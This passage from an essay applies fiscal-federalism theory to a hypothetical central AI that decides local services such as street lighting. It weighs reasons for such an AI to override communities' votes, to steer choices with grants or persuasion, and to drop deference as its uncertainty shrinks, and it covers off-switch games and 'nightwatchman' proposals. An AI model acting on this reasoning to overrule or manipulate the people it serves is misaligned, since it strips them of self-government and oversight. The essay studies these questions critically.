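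Oates later gave a practical defence. He concedes that a central government with full information and wide powers could in principle fit its services to each place. He thinks this unlikely because a central agency struggles to learn local tastes and costs, and because political pressure for equal treatment makes it hard to give one area more than another, even when that would be efficient.

The two obstacles may be connected. *Communication in Federal Politics* models a federal legislature whose delegates have reasons to distort what they tell one another about policy, sometimes so much that honest communication becomes impossible. The legislature then often chooses uniform policies, although no rule requires it to.

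Evidence from Norway suggests central control can suppress local differences. Agrawal and colleagues describe a reform that relaxed national rules on how local governments divided a fixed grant among services. Spending then began to follow local demand. Investment in Bolivia also matched local demand better after a reform gave localities more control, though the reform also increased their grants.

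A capable AI could remove much of the centre's ignorance about what communities want, and since it wouldn't stand for election, it could resist the pressure for equal treatment. Its designers might still want some uniformity as a safeguard, because a village can easily check whether it got as many lamps as the next village but would struggle to check whether forty was the right number for its tastes.

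### Legislators who share a tax

Besley and Coate, in *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods*, drop the uniformity assumption. In their model, the central government pays for local public goods from general taxation but can give each district a different level. They conclude that if governments were benevolent, centralization would not have the disadvantages that earlier writers stressed. The case for local choice would then have to rest on how political decisions are made.

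In the model, two districts each elect a representative to a central legislature. In one version, a representative chosen at random sets spending in both districts, much as a bare majority might take control of a budget. She gives her own district more than the other unless spillovers are perfect. With no spillovers, she gives the other district nothing, even though it pays half the taxes.

If the two communities with tastes of 6 and 2 split all costs equally and there is no spillover, then under the same rule a representative from community 1 chooses 12 units for her own community and none for community 2. That is twice what community 1 would choose if it paid the whole bill. Community 1 gains 36 and community 2 loses 36. A representative from community 2 would choose 4 units for her own community, which would gain 4 while community 1 lost 4. The total gain across both communities is zero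 in either case, compared with 20 under local choice.

With a spillover, the total is 48s whichever representative is in charge, compared with 20 + 24s under local choice. The centre therefore does better only when s is above about 0.83. Other tastes give other thresholds:

| Tastes a₁ and a₂ | Spillover above which a uniform centre beats local choice | Spillover above which a centre run by one representative beats local choice |
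|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 and 3 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 6 and 2 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| 7 and 1 | 0.38 | Never |

Besley and Coate use a different formula for benefits but, like Oates, find that weak spillovers favour local choice and that larger differences in taste generally raise the threshold. But in their model even identical communities should decide for themselves when spillovers are weak, because they compete for money even when they agree about lamps.

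In another version, the representatives cooperate and maximize their joint benefit, but voters can undermine this. When spillovers are weak, each district elects someone who wants more spending than its voters do, because the other district will pay half the bill. Both districts end up with too much spending.

### What misread tastes cost

A central AI has no home district and no voters to please, so the conflict over shared taxes needn't arise. But the AI might still serve someone other than the public. Writing about the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) points out that Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible, so a lack of information was not the cause.

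Suppose, though, that the AI is benevolent and knows every community's tastes. It then provides a₁ + s·a₂ in community 1 and a₂ + s·a₁ in community 2, which are the best levels for any value of s. Local choice matches them only when s = 0 and never improves on them, so there is no longer an efficiency case for it.

It returns if the AI makes mistakes. Suppose the AI misreads the tastes of communities 1 and 2 by e₁ and e₂, which are independent random errors, each with mean zero and variance σ². The first level is then off by e₁ + s·e₂ and the second by e₂ + s·e₁. Since the loss is half the square of each miss, the expected total loss is (1 + s²)σ².

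At s = 0.2, this is 1.04σ², while local choice loses 0.8. Local choice is therefore better only if σ² exceeds about 0.77, meaning the AI's typical error (the standard deviation, σ) exceeds about 0.88.

| Spillover s | Loss under local choice | Typical AI error above which local choice does better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.00 |

An error of 0.88 is about 15 percent of community 1's taste but 44 percent of community 2's. A very capable AI would probably make a smaller error on street lighting. But when spillovers are tiny, even a small error is enough to favour local choice.

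Errors do more damage if they are in the same direction. A quirk in its training might lead a single AI to overestimate how much everyone wants bright streets. If it misreads both communities by the same amount, its expected loss at s = 0.2 rises to 1.44σ², and local choice does better once σ² exceeds about 0.56.

All of this assumes that town councils know their residents' tastes perfectly, which they probably don't. If each council misjudges its residents as badly as the AI does, local choice loses 0.8 + σ² at s = 0.2. The AI loses 1.04σ², which is worse only if σ² exceeds 20. At that point the typical error is larger than the average taste, so neither the AI nor the councils know much about what residents want.

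An AI that makes mistakes would do better to pay each community for its spillovers than to set the levels itself. With payments, the AI's error about community 1's taste doesn't affect community 1's level, and its error about community 2's taste affects that level only through the spillover. The expected loss is s²σ², or about 0.03 when s = 0.2 and σ² = 0.77. At those values, local choice and direct control each have an expected loss of 0.8.

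If the communities also misjudge their own tastes, with variance τ², the loss is s²σ² + τ² under payments and (1 + s²)σ² under direct control. Payments are therefore better exactly when τ² is smaller than σ², whatever the spillover. Oates's argument from local knowledge still holds in a narrower form. As long as communities know their own tastes better than the AI does, they should choose the level, and the AI should pay them for what they give outsiders.

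### Local knowledge as data

Friedrich Hayek gave the classic reason for thinking that people on the spot will keep this advantage. He argued in a 1945 essay that much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among individuals and that nobody can collect it in one place. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether this will still be true when AI is far more powerful.

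Their model has a head office and several local managers, as in a chain of cafés. Managers put effort into things that no contract can fully specify, like learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. A manager who owns her ovens can still profit from that effort if she falls out with the head office, so she puts in more. As long as the knowledge stays in her head, the ovens are no use to the head office without her, and it is more efficient for her to own them. If AI turns what she knows into data that the head office can hold, the gains from running the cafés together can outweigh the weaker incentives she has when she doesn't own the ovens.

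With two managers, central ownership is certain to do better if λ > 1 + 3α. Here λ is how many times as much a manager's extra effort produces when the head office directs both cafés, and α is the share of her effort's value she could realize alone. If α is 0.1, the condition holds when coordination raises the productivity of her effort by more than 30 percent.

The head office also has to keep up with all the information. For N similar managers, of whom it can follow only K, the condition becomes

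λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α = 0.1, a head office that can follow only five of them needs coordination to make effort about 2.24 times as productive. If AI lets it follow all ten, coordination needs to make effort only about 12 percent more productive.

Businesses moved in this direction long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. One of the founders said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

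Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe conditions that favour local control. AI may handle rare situations badly because it has little data on them, and it may predict poorly when people's preferences are very idiosyncratic. Some decisions can't wait for a reply from the centre, though a parish council seldom makes decisions that urgent. People may also want a human to make some decisions, such as sentencing in court. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI's technical limits to matter less as it improves, but people may still want a human judge.

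The AI company Thinking Machines sides with Hayek. In a July 2026 statement, it called productive knowledge "tacit, local, fleeting" and said that collecting it for a centralized intelligence runs into the same problem as central planning (quoted from the *Wall Street Journal* by the economics blogger DBx, 2026). Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give examples on the other side, including AI systems that have learned workers' unwritten rules of thumb from records of experts at work.

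AI can also move knowledge from the centre to local units. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that much tacit knowledge is held at headquarters, such as how to market products and manage supplies. With a capable AI, the owner of one restaurant could forecast demand as well as a chain does. A village could likewise get expert engineering advice without joining a larger unit. The village would then be better able to govern itself, but it still wouldn't have any power that the central AI chose to keep.

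Goldfarb also doubts the step from a model of firms to conclusions about whole economies. Applying the model to communities is a further step. The head office wants to know what customers like so that it can sell more biscuits, and the manager's own taste doesn't matter. In a village, the people with the local knowledge are also the people the service is meant to satisfy. The AI may learn what they want by collecting their knowledge, but that doesn't settle whether it should decide for them.

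### Asking communities what they want

An AI that can't observe tastes can ask about them, but communities may have reason to lie. Suppose it sets the levels that would be best if the two communities' answers were true, and makes each community pay for its own provision. Community 2 can then cut its bill by claiming to want less. At s = 0.2, when each community's answer is its best response to the other's, community 2 reports a taste of about 0.9 instead of 2, and the AI provides 6.24 and 2.08 units instead of 6.4 and 3.2. The false reports cause a loss of 0.64, which is four-fifths of what the AI could have gained over local choice.

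If the communities share all costs equally, they exaggerate instead. With no spillover, each claims twice its real taste because its neighbour pays half the bill. The AI provides 12 units in one community and 4 in the other, and the costs use up the entire benefit. A well-meaning AI that believed these claims would waste as much as a legislature controlled by one district.

Communities that bargain with each other also have private information. Klibanoff and Morduch (1995), in *Decentralization, Externalities, and Efficiency*, find that when people have such information and nobody may override their autonomy, voluntary coordination can be fully efficient only if externalities are relatively large. Klibanoff and Poitevin compare bargaining between two localities with a benevolent central authority that effectively holds all the property rights. Either system can do better, even though the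 authority is benevolent, depending on how private and external benefits are distributed.

A central AI would have more evidence than a human authority for checking what communities say they want. It could compare a village's claims about street lighting with how many people walk home after midnight, and villagers would have to keep changing their behaviour to fool it. It could also charge each community for the effect its answer has on others, which can make honesty the best strategy. False reports are therefore a reason to design the questions and payments carefully, but only a weak reason to leave decisions with communities. They would still be a problem for grants, since a community can lie about how much it gains from a neighbour's street lighting.

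### Wants that form during the decision

Acemoglu emphasizes that Hayek cared about how people create information as well as how they use it. A community may not have a preference until it has to make a choice.

Suppose a village inherits a field, and hardly anyone has an opinion about how to use it. At a village meeting, a farmer mentions that the lower half floods, a teenager asks for somewhere to play football, and someone offers to plant apple trees. By the end, most of the village wants a football pitch on the upper half. An AI that had surveyed everyone the day before would not have found that preference.

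The AI might simulate the meeting instead. If nearly every simulated meeting ended with the pitch, the AI would have a good idea of what the village would choose. But suppose half ended with the pitch and half with an orchard, depending on who happened to speak first. Even a more intelligent AI couldn't tell which one the village wants, because the village has no preference until it actually meets.

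This argument doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable, but it applies only where people haven't made up their minds. It doesn't protect villagers who have wanted dark streets for thirty years, since the AI can read that preference.

People also learn by deciding. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarizes work by Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar on how AI can give people less reason to learn. People who study their own problems usually pick up general knowledge along the way, which adds to what society knows. If they rely on AI instead, that shared knowledge shrinks, and in the extreme case useful general knowledge gradually disappears.

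Something similar could happen to a village that stopped deciding about its drains. After twenty years, there might be nobody left in the village who knew enough to have a sensible opinion, and the AI would then have a better excuse for ignoring whatever opinions people still had. An efficiency calculation for a single year would not include this harm.

### Learning from different policies

Defenders of federalism often say that local governments are laboratories, because each can try something and the rest can copy what works. Breton credits Pierre Salmon with identifying a related benefit, which is that voters judge their own government by comparing it with others. Voters in a town whose roads are full of holes have more reason to blame their government if the next town's roads are smooth.

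But local governments experiment less than they should. Suppose testing a new kind of drain costs a town 10, and the result is worth 1 to each of twenty towns. The test is worth 20 in total, but no town will pay for it alone. A central AI could fund the test and assign designs to towns at random, which would avoid the problem faced by the researchers who searched Brazilian archives for municipalities that had almost split. If the aim is to learn which of several known policies works best, an AI would probably run better experiments than independent towns do.

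Independent towns may be better at producing new ideas than a single AI. If each of twenty towns has an independent 10 percent chance of thinking of a better drain, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 88 percent. Twenty plans from one AI could share the same blind spot, which would leave the probability at 10 percent. The towns' advantage disappears if the AI can find the better drain almost every time, or if all twenty towns ask the same AI for ideas.

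A village also consents to the risk of a flooded street when it votes to try shallow drains, but not when the AI assigns them. The AI could ask for volunteers and pay them, but the evidence would be somewhat less reliable, since volunteers may differ from everyone else.

### What deciding is worth

Some people value governing themselves even when someone else would reach the same decision. In the two-community model at s = 0.2, a perfect AI produces a total net benefit of 25.6 and local choice produces 24.8. Purely local choice is therefore better overall if the two communities together value making their own decisions at more than 0.8, or about 3 percent of the AI's total. At s = 0.5, this threshold rises to 5 out of 37, or nearly 14 percent.

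These losses arise only if the communities have to choose between deciding for themselves and taking account of their neighbours. They can do both if the AI pays for spillovers and lets them set the levels. They would bear the full loss only where payments don't work, for example where almost all of the benefit goes to outsiders.

The value of self-government also depends on the size of the community. A voter has much more reason to feel that she helped decide about the lamps when she is one of forty than when she is one of four million, even though both systems count as local from the centre's point of view. Some people would rather not think about street lighting at all. A village whose residents felt this way could hand control of its lamps to the AI, provided that it could take control back.

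## Why the theorem cannot choose between actual and idealized values

In the calculations so far, the central AI tried to give communities what they wanted, and its only mistakes were in estimating those wants. An AI that acts on idealized values has a different aim, so it may know exactly how many lamps a village wants and still think the village should have more.

The decentralization theorem can't settle that disagreement, because its definition of welfare already favours one side. A level of lighting counts as efficient if it suits the residents' current tastes. Oates recommends local provision because it is "responsive to the demands of the local citizenry". Musgrave likewise writes that if communities have different preferences, "there is everything to be said for permitting them to differ" in what they provide, just as individuals may spend their money as they like when this affects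 nobody else.

Economists call the assumption behind this *consumer sovereignty*. *The normative problem of merit goods in perspective* (Desmarais-Tremblay, 2016) splits it into two parts. The first is a factual claim that people choose rationally and know what is good for them. The second is a principle that all individual preferences, and nothing else, should count in judging social welfare. The central AI rejects the factual claim but can keep most of the principle, since idealized values are in some sense still people's own.

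### The same lamps by two measures

Suppose again that the two communities have tastes of 6 and 2 and there are no spillovers, but the AI has worked out that on reflection their tastes would be 4 and 3. Community 1 is more afraid of crime than it would be if it knew the figures, and community 2 doesn't realize how many of its older residents fall in the dark. Left alone, they provide 6 and 2 units.

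As before, a community that misses its best level by d loses d²/2.

| Who decides | Levels | Loss by actual tastes | Loss by idealized tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each community | 6 and 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| The AI, with one level for both | 3.5 and 3.5 | 4.25 | 0.25 |
| The AI, with a level for each | 4 and 3 | 2.5 | 0 |

By the idealized measure, local choice loses 2.5, while the AI can avoid any loss by fitting the level to each community. Even if the AI had to provide the same level in both, it would lose only a tenth as much as the communities do. So the AI has a reason to take over even though neither community's lamps affect anyone outside it.

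Oates's proof still works if idealized tastes replace actual ones throughout. It then shows that levels of 4 and 3 do at least as well as any uniform level. But this result is about levels, not who chooses them, so it supports local choice only if the communities would choose the efficient levels themselves, and these two would choose 6 and 2.

Someone who measures welfare by actual tastes would reply, also correctly, that the AI's levels lose 2.5. The two sides disagree about what to measure, so more data about lamps wouldn't end the argument.

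The AI's reason to intervene grows with the square of the gap between actual and idealized tastes. If the two differed by 0.2 in each community, local choice would lose only 0.04 in total. The AI therefore has the strongest reason to intervene where people's wishes are furthest from what it thinks they would want, which is probably also where they would most resent the interference.

### Merit goods

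Economists have argued about a smaller version of this problem since the 1950s, when Musgrave introduced the concept of merit wants for cases in which governments overrule consumers. *Merit goods* (Cserne and Desmarais-Tremblay, 2021) lists free school lunches and subsidized housing among his first examples of merit goods. Parents could buy a school lunch, so it isn't a public good like street lighting. The government pays because it thinks children should have lunch regardless of what their parents would have bought.

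Charles McLure, a former student of Musgrave's, called merit wants "a normatively empty box". If a school lunch benefits other people, the ordinary theory of spillovers already covers it. If it doesn't, providing it overrides preferences that Musgrave's own theory was supposed to respect. The AI's case for changing the lamps is plainly of the second kind.

Others tried to fit merit goods back into the theory, as Desmarais-Tremblay recounts. John Head thought the underlying problem was that ignorance or irrationality often keeps people from evaluating the benefits correctly. Agnar Sandmo suggested keeping people's own tastes but using the planner's better estimates of the risks. Kaushik Basu proposed judging efficiency by *retrospective choices*, the ones people would make looking back, because people learn the quality of some goods only by using them, they discount the future, and their tastes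 change. He thought this could justify compulsory education. It could also justify keeping a village's lamps on, if one dark winter would have changed the villagers' minds.

In *Merit Goods* (2018), a dictionary entry first published in 1987, Musgrave says that imposing people's "higher" preferences on their "lower" ones stays within consumer sovereignty. That stretches the term a long way, because an AI could then overrule every vote in the village and still describe the villagers as sovereign.

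Musgrave writes that a central government in a federation may encourage a local service because the service has spillovers or because the centre values it more highly than local people do. He notes that correcting a spillover may not count as interfering with preferences. *The Political Economy of the Standard Level of Services* also lists both spillovers and merit goods as reasons to centralize.

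Musgrave's preferred tool for encouraging a local service is a matching grant, but grants can defeat the purpose of a domain governed by actual preferences. Suppose the AI pays a third of community 2's lighting costs and charges community 1 a tax equal to half its costs. The communities then vote for 3 and 4 units respectively. Nobody coerces the voters, yet the AI gets exactly the levels it intended. The designers would therefore have to forbid the AI both to give orders and to use prices to correct people's preferences.

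They would also need a rule about persuasion. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that people's wants form partly through their dealings with a system, so an AI that satisfies revealed preferences may also be shaping them. After ten years of reading the AI's leaflets about crime, community 1 might sincerely want 4 units. This would seem fine if the leaflets were accurate and people could ignore them. But if the AI had chosen each sentence for its effect on a particular reader, the vote would be weak evidence of what the community wanted for itself.

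### An AI that aims at extrapolated wishes

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* targets idealized values in every case, not just exceptional ones. He wouldn't settle conflicts between them by simple majority. A minor, confused preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent.

Some of his rules would restrain the AI. Under one, it would need less agreement among people's extrapolated selves to prevent something than to bring about something specific. In his example, our distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. An AI that followed this rule might stop a village from ripping out its lamps but be slow to install new ones. Later in the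 essay, however, he treats these rules as features of a pleasant world that the system might choose, and no longer wants to build them in from the start without good reason.

His scheme also gives some weight to a person's present decision, but that decision may be overridden if the person's future self would "predictably shriek in horror". He expects direct voting to take over once people are wise enough for their decisions to match their extrapolated wishes. This gives little protection to a village whose vote the AI considers mistaken, because votes become decisive only once they no longer conflict with idealized values.

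An AI with this kind of target needs some further reason to leave the lamps to the village. Four premises might supply one:

- People have authority over their own affairs even when they are mistaken.
- The AI is uncertain what people's idealized values are.
- People's idealized selves would want communities to decide.
- Rule is legitimate only if the governed can accept it.

A premise supports a *firm domain* if the village's vote stands no matter how much the AI expects to gain by overruling it. It supports only a presumption if the AI may override the vote when the gain is large enough or the AI is confident enough.

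### Authority even when mistaken

The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that each person is sovereign over his own life. In a passage quoted in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he writes that a person must decide what to do with his life "for better or worse", within the private realm where other people's interests are not directly involved. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) explains that this sovereignty is all or nothing, so it doesn't matter how large the self-harm is or how little coercion would prevent it.

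The premise, then, supports a firm domain for individuals, provided that the AI treats the right as a limit. If the AI instead subtracted 0.4 for each violation, it would still overrule both communities, because changing community 1's level would gain 2 and changing community 2's would gain 0.5.

Feinberg's right covers only the voluntary choices of competent people, and an AI might take advantage of that. A choice made in ignorance may not be fully voluntary, and everyone is ignorant compared with a very capable AI. The designers would need a standard that people can meet, perhaps that a choice is voluntary once the person has heard the relevant facts and sticks to it. The AI could then tell Fred where the diamond is, but it couldn't hand him the other box on the grounds that he had failed to understand.

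Extending the right to communities is harder. Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, models personal sovereignty on the sovereignty of nations, which he contrasts with the autonomy a state grants to a region. Britain may give Scotland home rule, but on his account that is a "revocable privilege", whereas sovereignty is a right. He says the comparison between persons and nations is limited because a nation's parts are people, while a person's parts, such as desires and organs, have no rights of their own. Outsiders may therefore intervene when a state sets out to exterminate some of its own population, but not to protect a man's appendix from him.

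If a village votes 60 to 40 to switch off its lamps, the 40 who lost have not exercised authority over their own affairs. Under Feinberg's argument, the village would have a firm domain only if each member had agreed to be bound by such votes, as members of a religious order might. But most people are born in a village or move there for work. To protect an ordinary village's vote, the designers would have to add that a group has its own claim to self-determination. Some defenders of subsidiarity accept this, but it doesn't follow from the sovereignty of individuals.

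### Doubt about what people would want

Suppose the AI's estimates of idealized tastes have the same kind of random error as its earlier readings of actual tastes, with variance σ² for each community. With no spillovers, its expected loss for the two communities is σ². Local choice loses 2.5 by the idealized measure, so it does better than the AI only if σ² exceeds 2.5. The AI's typical error would then be more than about 1.58, which is 40 percent of community 1's idealized taste and over half of community 2's.

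Local choice is much harder to justify here than when the AI was only trying to read actual tastes. In that case, without spillovers, any error by the AI was enough to favour local choice. When the target is idealized values, the communities make errors too, so the AI's errors only have to be smaller than theirs for central choice to be better.

The AI's errors could exceed 1.58, because nobody can observe what a village would want after thirty years of study, whereas people reveal their actual tastes every day. But even an AI with errors that large would have a better option than deferring. Suppose its estimates and the communities' votes are equally inaccurate guides to idealized tastes, each with an average squared error of 2.5, and their errors are independent. The AI does best by averaging the two, which cuts the expected loss to 1.25. If community 1 votes for 6 units and the AI's estimate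 is 4, the AI would provide 5, using the vote as evidence without letting the community decide.

Some proposals for controllable AI rely on this kind of uncertainty. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes *assistance games*, models in which a robot doesn't know what a human wants and treats the human's behaviour as evidence. In one of them, the off-switch game, the robot can have a reason to leave its off switch working, because if the human presses it, the robot's plan was probably bad.

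Suppose the AI has a plan for the village that is equally likely to bring a gain of 3 or a loss of 1. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected gain is 1. If it lets the villagers veto the plan and they always judge correctly, the expected gain is 1.5. If they judge correctly only with probability q, the expected gain is 2q − 0.5, so the veto is worth keeping only when q is above three-quarters. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reports that in the original analysis, too, the robot's best action depended on the human's rationality as well as on its own uncertainty. An actual-preference domain is meant for cases in which the AI thinks people are judging badly, but the AI would have the least reason to keep their veto in those cases.

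Uncertainty can also shrink. *Fully updated deference* describes an AI that defers to people because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. Such an AI may do better by observing them until it has learned what they know, after which it has no reason to defer. *Fully updated deference is not a strong argument* disputes how much this damages the general approach of making AI uncertain about its goals, but doesn't endorse that approach. The case for local choice could fail before the AI had learned everything. With these two communities, the AI would have a reason to take over as soon as its typical error fell below 1.58. Uncertainty therefore supports only a presumption for local choice, which weakens as the AI improves.

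### What improved people would choose

The villagers' idealized selves might want 4 units of lighting and also want their actual selves to decide. If so, an AI that followed their idealized values would leave the choice of lighting to the villagers. Yudkowsky hopes for something similar when he suggests that extrapolated wishes should set a few background rules and not run people's lives. But he calls such suggestions guesses, and wants the system to work out whether people would endorse them. If people's extrapolated selves didn't want anyone to carry out their wishes, his system would replace itself or shut down.

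Improved people would probably endorse local choice on some subjects but not others. In the lamp example, they would endorse it only if they valued the communities' self-government at more than 2.5. That seems plausible for lamps, but less so for a decision that would leave half the village's children unable to read. Many adults are glad that somebody made them go to school, but some people who regret a marriage would still be appalled if their parents had been able to forbid it.

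They might endorse a standing rule that the village decides about lighting, mistakes included, or they might want the AI to step in whenever the harm from a mistake would exceed some limit. The AI has to work out which, and if it can misread their idealized taste for lamps, it can also misread their idealized attitude to self-government. It might also reach a different answer next year. So this premise supports a presumption of self-government that lasts only as long as the AI's extrapolation supports it. The designers could make the AI settle the question once and treat the answer as permanent, but then the village's domain would be secure because the designers had bound the AI.

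### What the governed can accept

Someone can know better without having a right to rule. A doctor who is right about your diet, for example, still has no right to control what you eat. The philosopher David Estlund calls the contrary assumption the "expert/boss fallacy", and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) applies this idea to a superintelligent authority.

Rost draws on several theories of legitimacy that would count against such an authority. John Rawls holds that people with power must be able to justify its use with reasons citizens can follow, and an AI's reasons may be too complicated. Jürgen Habermas argues that law should come from discussion among free and equal citizens, and an AI is not one of them. Rost thinks better institutions alone won't solve the problem of incomprehensible reasons, and that it calls for new political theory.

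An AI can't escape these objections by acting without giving anyone orders, as it does when it simply keeps the lamps on. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* notes that the question of coercion arises as soon as an AI restricts people's freedom to act as they wish.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* treats conditions of legitimacy as limits on which solutions are admissible, "not as preferences to be weighed against efficiency". On that view, the 2.5 the AI could gain by taking over the lamps is irrelevant, and the premise supports a firm domain.

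How much the domain protects depends on what "can accept" means. According to Cserne and Desmarais-Tremblay, Musgrave rejected a benevolent despot providing merit goods and wanted policies that the population could accept under ideal conditions of deliberation. A central AI that acted on what people would want on reflection could pass that test almost automatically, because people who deliberated ideally would presumably accept its decisions. The premise protects the village's vote only if it requires acceptance by the villagers as they are now.

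That stricter requirement can't apply to every decision separately, or a town that pollutes a river could block any rule against it. It makes more sense as a condition on the whole division of powers between the AI and the communities. People might then insist on keeping control of their schools but be glad to let the AI manage the lamps. Their acceptance would make the division firm, but it might leave few decisions to the communities.

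Joseph Raz's theory is more favorable to the AI. He thinks an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Rost notes that they needn't understand its reasoning, as long as they can assess its track record independently. Villagers could judge the AI's record on street lighting fairly well by counting how many people fall after dark, but they would find it much harder to judge its record on raising children or worship. Under Raz's test, the village's claim to control its street lighting is only a presumption, which the AI could overcome by lighting the streets well for a few years.

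Philip Pettit's theory is more demanding than any of these. He defines freedom as having no one who can interfere with you arbitrarily, whether or not they do. Under that definition, an AI that never touched the village's lamps would still dominate the villagers if it could take control whenever it liked and they had no effective way to stop it.

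## Proposals that give an AI only the widest harms

One way to protect the village's vote is to give the AI authority only over harms that reach far beyond the village. Several recent proposals divide power roughly this way. They resemble the rule that a decision belongs to the smallest unit that contains its effects, but none derives its levels from Oates's theorem.

### An AI in every star system

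*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from the research institute Forethought, imagines a future in which people have spread to other stars and each star system can defend itself against its neighbours, so nobody needs a distant government for protection. A single rogue system could still harm everyone else by racing to grab unclaimed resources and wasting much of their value on speed. It could also set off a disaster that spreads across the universe, if physics allows one. The standard example is vacuum decay, in which a bubble growing at the speed of light destroys every particle it reaches.

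Forethought would therefore put a superintelligent AI, a *nightwatchman*, on every probe that leaves the solar system. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people. The nightwatchman would stay stronger than anyone in its colony and enforce a short universal code: respect property rights, don't destroy the universe, and don't create suffering on an astronomical scale. It would also stop any probe from leaving without a copy of itself. The inhabitants would otherwise govern themselves however they liked.

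The nightwatchman would leave each star system an actual-preference domain that covers everything outside the code. If colonists voted to switch off their street lamps, the nightwatchman would have no reason to interfere. Forethought contrasts this with a wise AI that makes all the important decisions in each system, which is similar to the central AI.

The nightwatchmen have to be local because news that someone had conquered another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive, too late for a distant enforcer to prevent it. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a nineteenth-century ship took to sail from England to Australia. Oates had a different concern about distant authority, that it didn't know what people in each place wanted. That matters less here because hardly anyone wants vacuum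 decay, so a uniform rule against it overrides few people's preferences.

The nightwatchman proposal resembles fiscal federalism except in how it handles medium-sized harms. Oates's approach weighs spillovers against differences in taste and allows for units of many sizes. The nightwatchman's code has only two levels, the star system and everyone. If two moons share a water supply, the code doesn't determine which of them controls it.

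Colonists could deal with some spillovers between systems through contracts that the nightwatchmen enforce. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy each promise to use some of their resources for a purpose the other cares about. If Andy cheats, Earl won't find out for two million years, and he will have kept his own promise all that time. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could hold Andy to his promise from the start. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that nightwatchmen might collect taxes for galaxy-wide public goods such as scientific research.

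Forethought takes the idea from the space governance supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. Forethought quotes the supplement's suggestion that probes carry such an AI to stop colonists from sending out more probes "to seize space resources that belong to others".

An AI that protects property also protects whatever distribution of property it starts with. In the AI 2040 scenario, people receive claims on space that they can sell. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that those who were rich when superintelligence arrived could buy up other people's galaxies and keep them forever. It compares this to Russia's privatization vouchers, which most people sold cheaply to a few buyers, and proposes banning sales of the claims or leaving most of space for later rounds of allocation. The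 supplement considers a waiting period before people can sell, and something like the later rounds. Under any of these rules, even a short code would decide how ownership of space is allocated before any colony held its first vote.

### Bargaining under the law

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Krier writes about Earth and expects many AI agents instead of one ruler. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and its neighbours could make a private deal and wouldn't need regulation. Bargaining is usually expensive because people have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier thinks personal AI agents could do all this cheaply. If your child has asthma, your agent would quote a high price to any diesel lorry driver who wanted to use your street, and the driver's agent would either pay it or choose another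 route. The price would drop to zero for a neighbour in labour who needed the fastest way to hospital.

Krier arranges the rules for these agents in three nested layers:

- The law comes first. The state forbids agents to help with crimes, protects people from violence, and enforces the contracts that agents make.
- Within the law, the companies that provide agents set their own terms. Krier's reason is that they are voluntary associations, and an unhappy customer can go to a competitor.
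- Within those terms, the agent serves its user, whose own preferences and values it is supposed to represent.

These layers determine whom an agent obeys, and their size doesn't depend on how far spillovers reach. A company's customers may live all over the world and have no effect on one another. The middle layer is more like Tiebout's towns, which people choose between, than like a district between village and province.

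Krier also leaves most spillovers to the lowest level of decision-making. The lorry's fumes reach everyone on the street, but its owner still decides where it goes and pays for the harm. The charges and grants in fiscal federalism work the same way. For questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier would let agents switch from payments to equal votes, so that the rich don't outbid everyone else.

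Before anyone can bargain, someone also has to decide whether residents start with a right to quiet or a right to make noise. That choice affects who ends up richer. It can also change the outcome, since a poor farmer who needs cash now may accept a low price for the right to pollute his land. Krier calls this a constitutional choice and would leave it to existing law and democratic politics.

Krier makes an exception for catastrophe. Someone who wants to release a pathogen isn't trying to bargain, and Krier thinks some risks can't be priced. He would have the state forbid them as part of its duty to protect people from violence. He has in mind a democratic state that gradually automates its work. It would have the powers that Forethought gives to the nightwatchman, plus courts, criminal law and constitutional rights.

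### Stewards without a ruler

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposes AI stewards that each look after one place or community. Tang calls them *kami*, after the Shinto spirits of particular rivers, forests and trees. A river's steward would have no authority over the forest. Its designers would cap its resources, give it an expiry date and require fresh democratic approval before it took on anything new.

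Tang appeals directly to subsidiarity, under which communities solve the problems they can locally and pass the rest up through shared procedures. The argument is about care and participation more than efficiency. Tang compares letting AI make all our decisions, even good ones, to sending a robot to the gym to exercise for us. The stewards' areas may also overlap. Since people belong to many communities at once, no single steward could dominate every part of a person's life. Ostrom found much the same protection in overlapping governments.

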